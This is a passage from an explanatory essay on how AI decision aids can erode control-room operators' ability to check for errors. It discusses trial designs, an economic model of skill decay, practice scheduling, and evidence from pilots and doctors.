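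Many trials instead switch the aid on and off at random from case to case. This can mislead, because the aid has already changed the behaviour of the people handling the unaided cases. Budzyń and colleagues make this point about trials in their own field. If one looks only at the months after the AI arrived, it seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors' rate was 28.4% before they used it.

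In Wang and Baiocchi's design, some people always have the aid, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. A trial with 12 monthly periods needs at least 24 people, one for each schedule. Few control rooms have that many operators to spare, so several plants would have to take part. The design also assumes that one person's aid does not affect another's decisions, which is unrealistic for a crew. Researchers would therefore have to assign whole crews to each schedule, which would require even more people. The algorithm must also stay the same throughout the trial, which could be awkward for a supplier that updates its model every few months.

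A control-room study would also have to include rare faults, since operators may go a year without meeting one. Researchers can stage them in a simulator, but the testing takes a long time. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calculate that even a test with 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't could not detect a small decline in one person. At 15 minutes a case, as at the simulated methanol tank, those 200 cases would take each operator 50 hours. Researchers would have to combine results across many operators, or get more information from each trial by recording which readings the operator opened.

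Gan and Gan suggest introducing the tool to teams in random order and testing everyone at intervals without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training. If the training prevented a decline, that would be good evidence that lost practice had caused the decline in the other teams.

### Why a better checker can leave people less able to check

Gan and Gan also present a mathematical model of an organisation that relies on both people and an automatic checker to find a particular kind of error. In the model, people's skill fades without practice, practice and training cost money, and the checker sometimes stops working. The organisation pays for the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the harm from missed errors.

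With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of catching an error is

Φ(√(*B* + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

*B* is the evidence that someone without special training would have (0.25 in their example), *K* is what skilled people add, *G* is what the checker adds, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

The main result follows from the shape of this curve. If *K* rises from 2 to 3, the chance of catching an error rises from 68% to 76% with a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with an excellent one (*G* = 16). Skill is therefore worth less to the organisation while a good checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it and has less to fall back on when the checker fails.

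The table shows a simulation of this model after a long period in which the checker worked.

| Checker | Skill (*K*) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the best checker gives managers the lowest total cost, even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error. Complacency plays no part in this result. Averaged over good and bad periods, managers miss 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. A company could therefore make a sensible economic decision and end up with operators who cannot take over. If it wants operators who can, it has to make that a separate requirement.

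The figures are invented, and they depend on how fast skill fades and how often the checker fails. The model covers only a checker that has visibly stopped working, not operators who follow wrong advice from one that seems fine. It treats the evidence from people and from the checker as independent, so its results would be too optimistic when a stuck flowmeter gives both a wrong reading. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by showing readings that only a skilled operator can interpret, and the main result may not hold for them.

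### How much unaided practice to schedule

A promise to retrain people after the aid fails is not enough, because training takes time to work. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill people need at the moment of failure:

starting skill = required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1)

where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period without practice and *L* is the number of periods before new training helps. If 90% survives each month and training takes four months to have an effect, operators must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 times the skill they need.

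This also gives a way to set a practice schedule. To stay at 1.37, operators have to replace the 10% they lose each month, or about 0.14. If an hour of unaided diagnosis added 0.02 (an invented figure), they would need about seven hours a month. If they lost only 5% a month, they could start at a lower level and would need about three hours. The right amount of practice depends heavily on how fast operators' skill fades, and nobody has measured that for diagnosing faults in a control room.

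Existing rules set minimum practice requirements, but they were not written for operators who use AI advisers. Gan and Gan describe the American rule that a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay active, and must complete 40 supervised hours after falling short. An operator who spent those shifts accepting an AI's diagnoses would meet this requirement without diagnosing anything. American rules also require an annual operating test and practice of abnormal events, which would do more to maintain diagnostic skill if operators did them without the AI.

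The evidence that practice helps is strongest for manual skills. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total experience was. In 2013, American regulators encouraged airlines to schedule more manual flying, but three years later government auditors found that the regulators could not tell how often pilots flew manually.

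What people practise also matters. Casner and colleagues doubt that moving the controls by hand while following the flight director's commands maintains pilots' instrument skills. An operator who types in a flow recommended by an AI is practising in a similar way. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better on the three instrument failures than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. A plant that rehearses the same nitrogen failure every year could have the same problem.

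MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers have long had to stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Simulators are the obvious way to practice such tasks. Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught doctors specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. This finding is about learning a skill, and keeping one for years may take a different amount of practice.

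Van de Sande and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of how well doctors do with and without AI, which is a good idea. Like Bainbridge, they also recommend scheduling time to work without the automation. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI for nearly half of their examinations, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, switching it off on some days was not enough to prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed, which ordinary examinations don't provide.

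Another option is to make unaided judgement part of every decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if the two disagree, a second person decides. Across ten existing datasets of one-off judgements, the procedure was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. They did not test whether the procedure preserves skill, though it would at least give people constant practice. A control room could use it for decisions made a day ahead, such as switching plans for a power grid, when a second operator has time to look.
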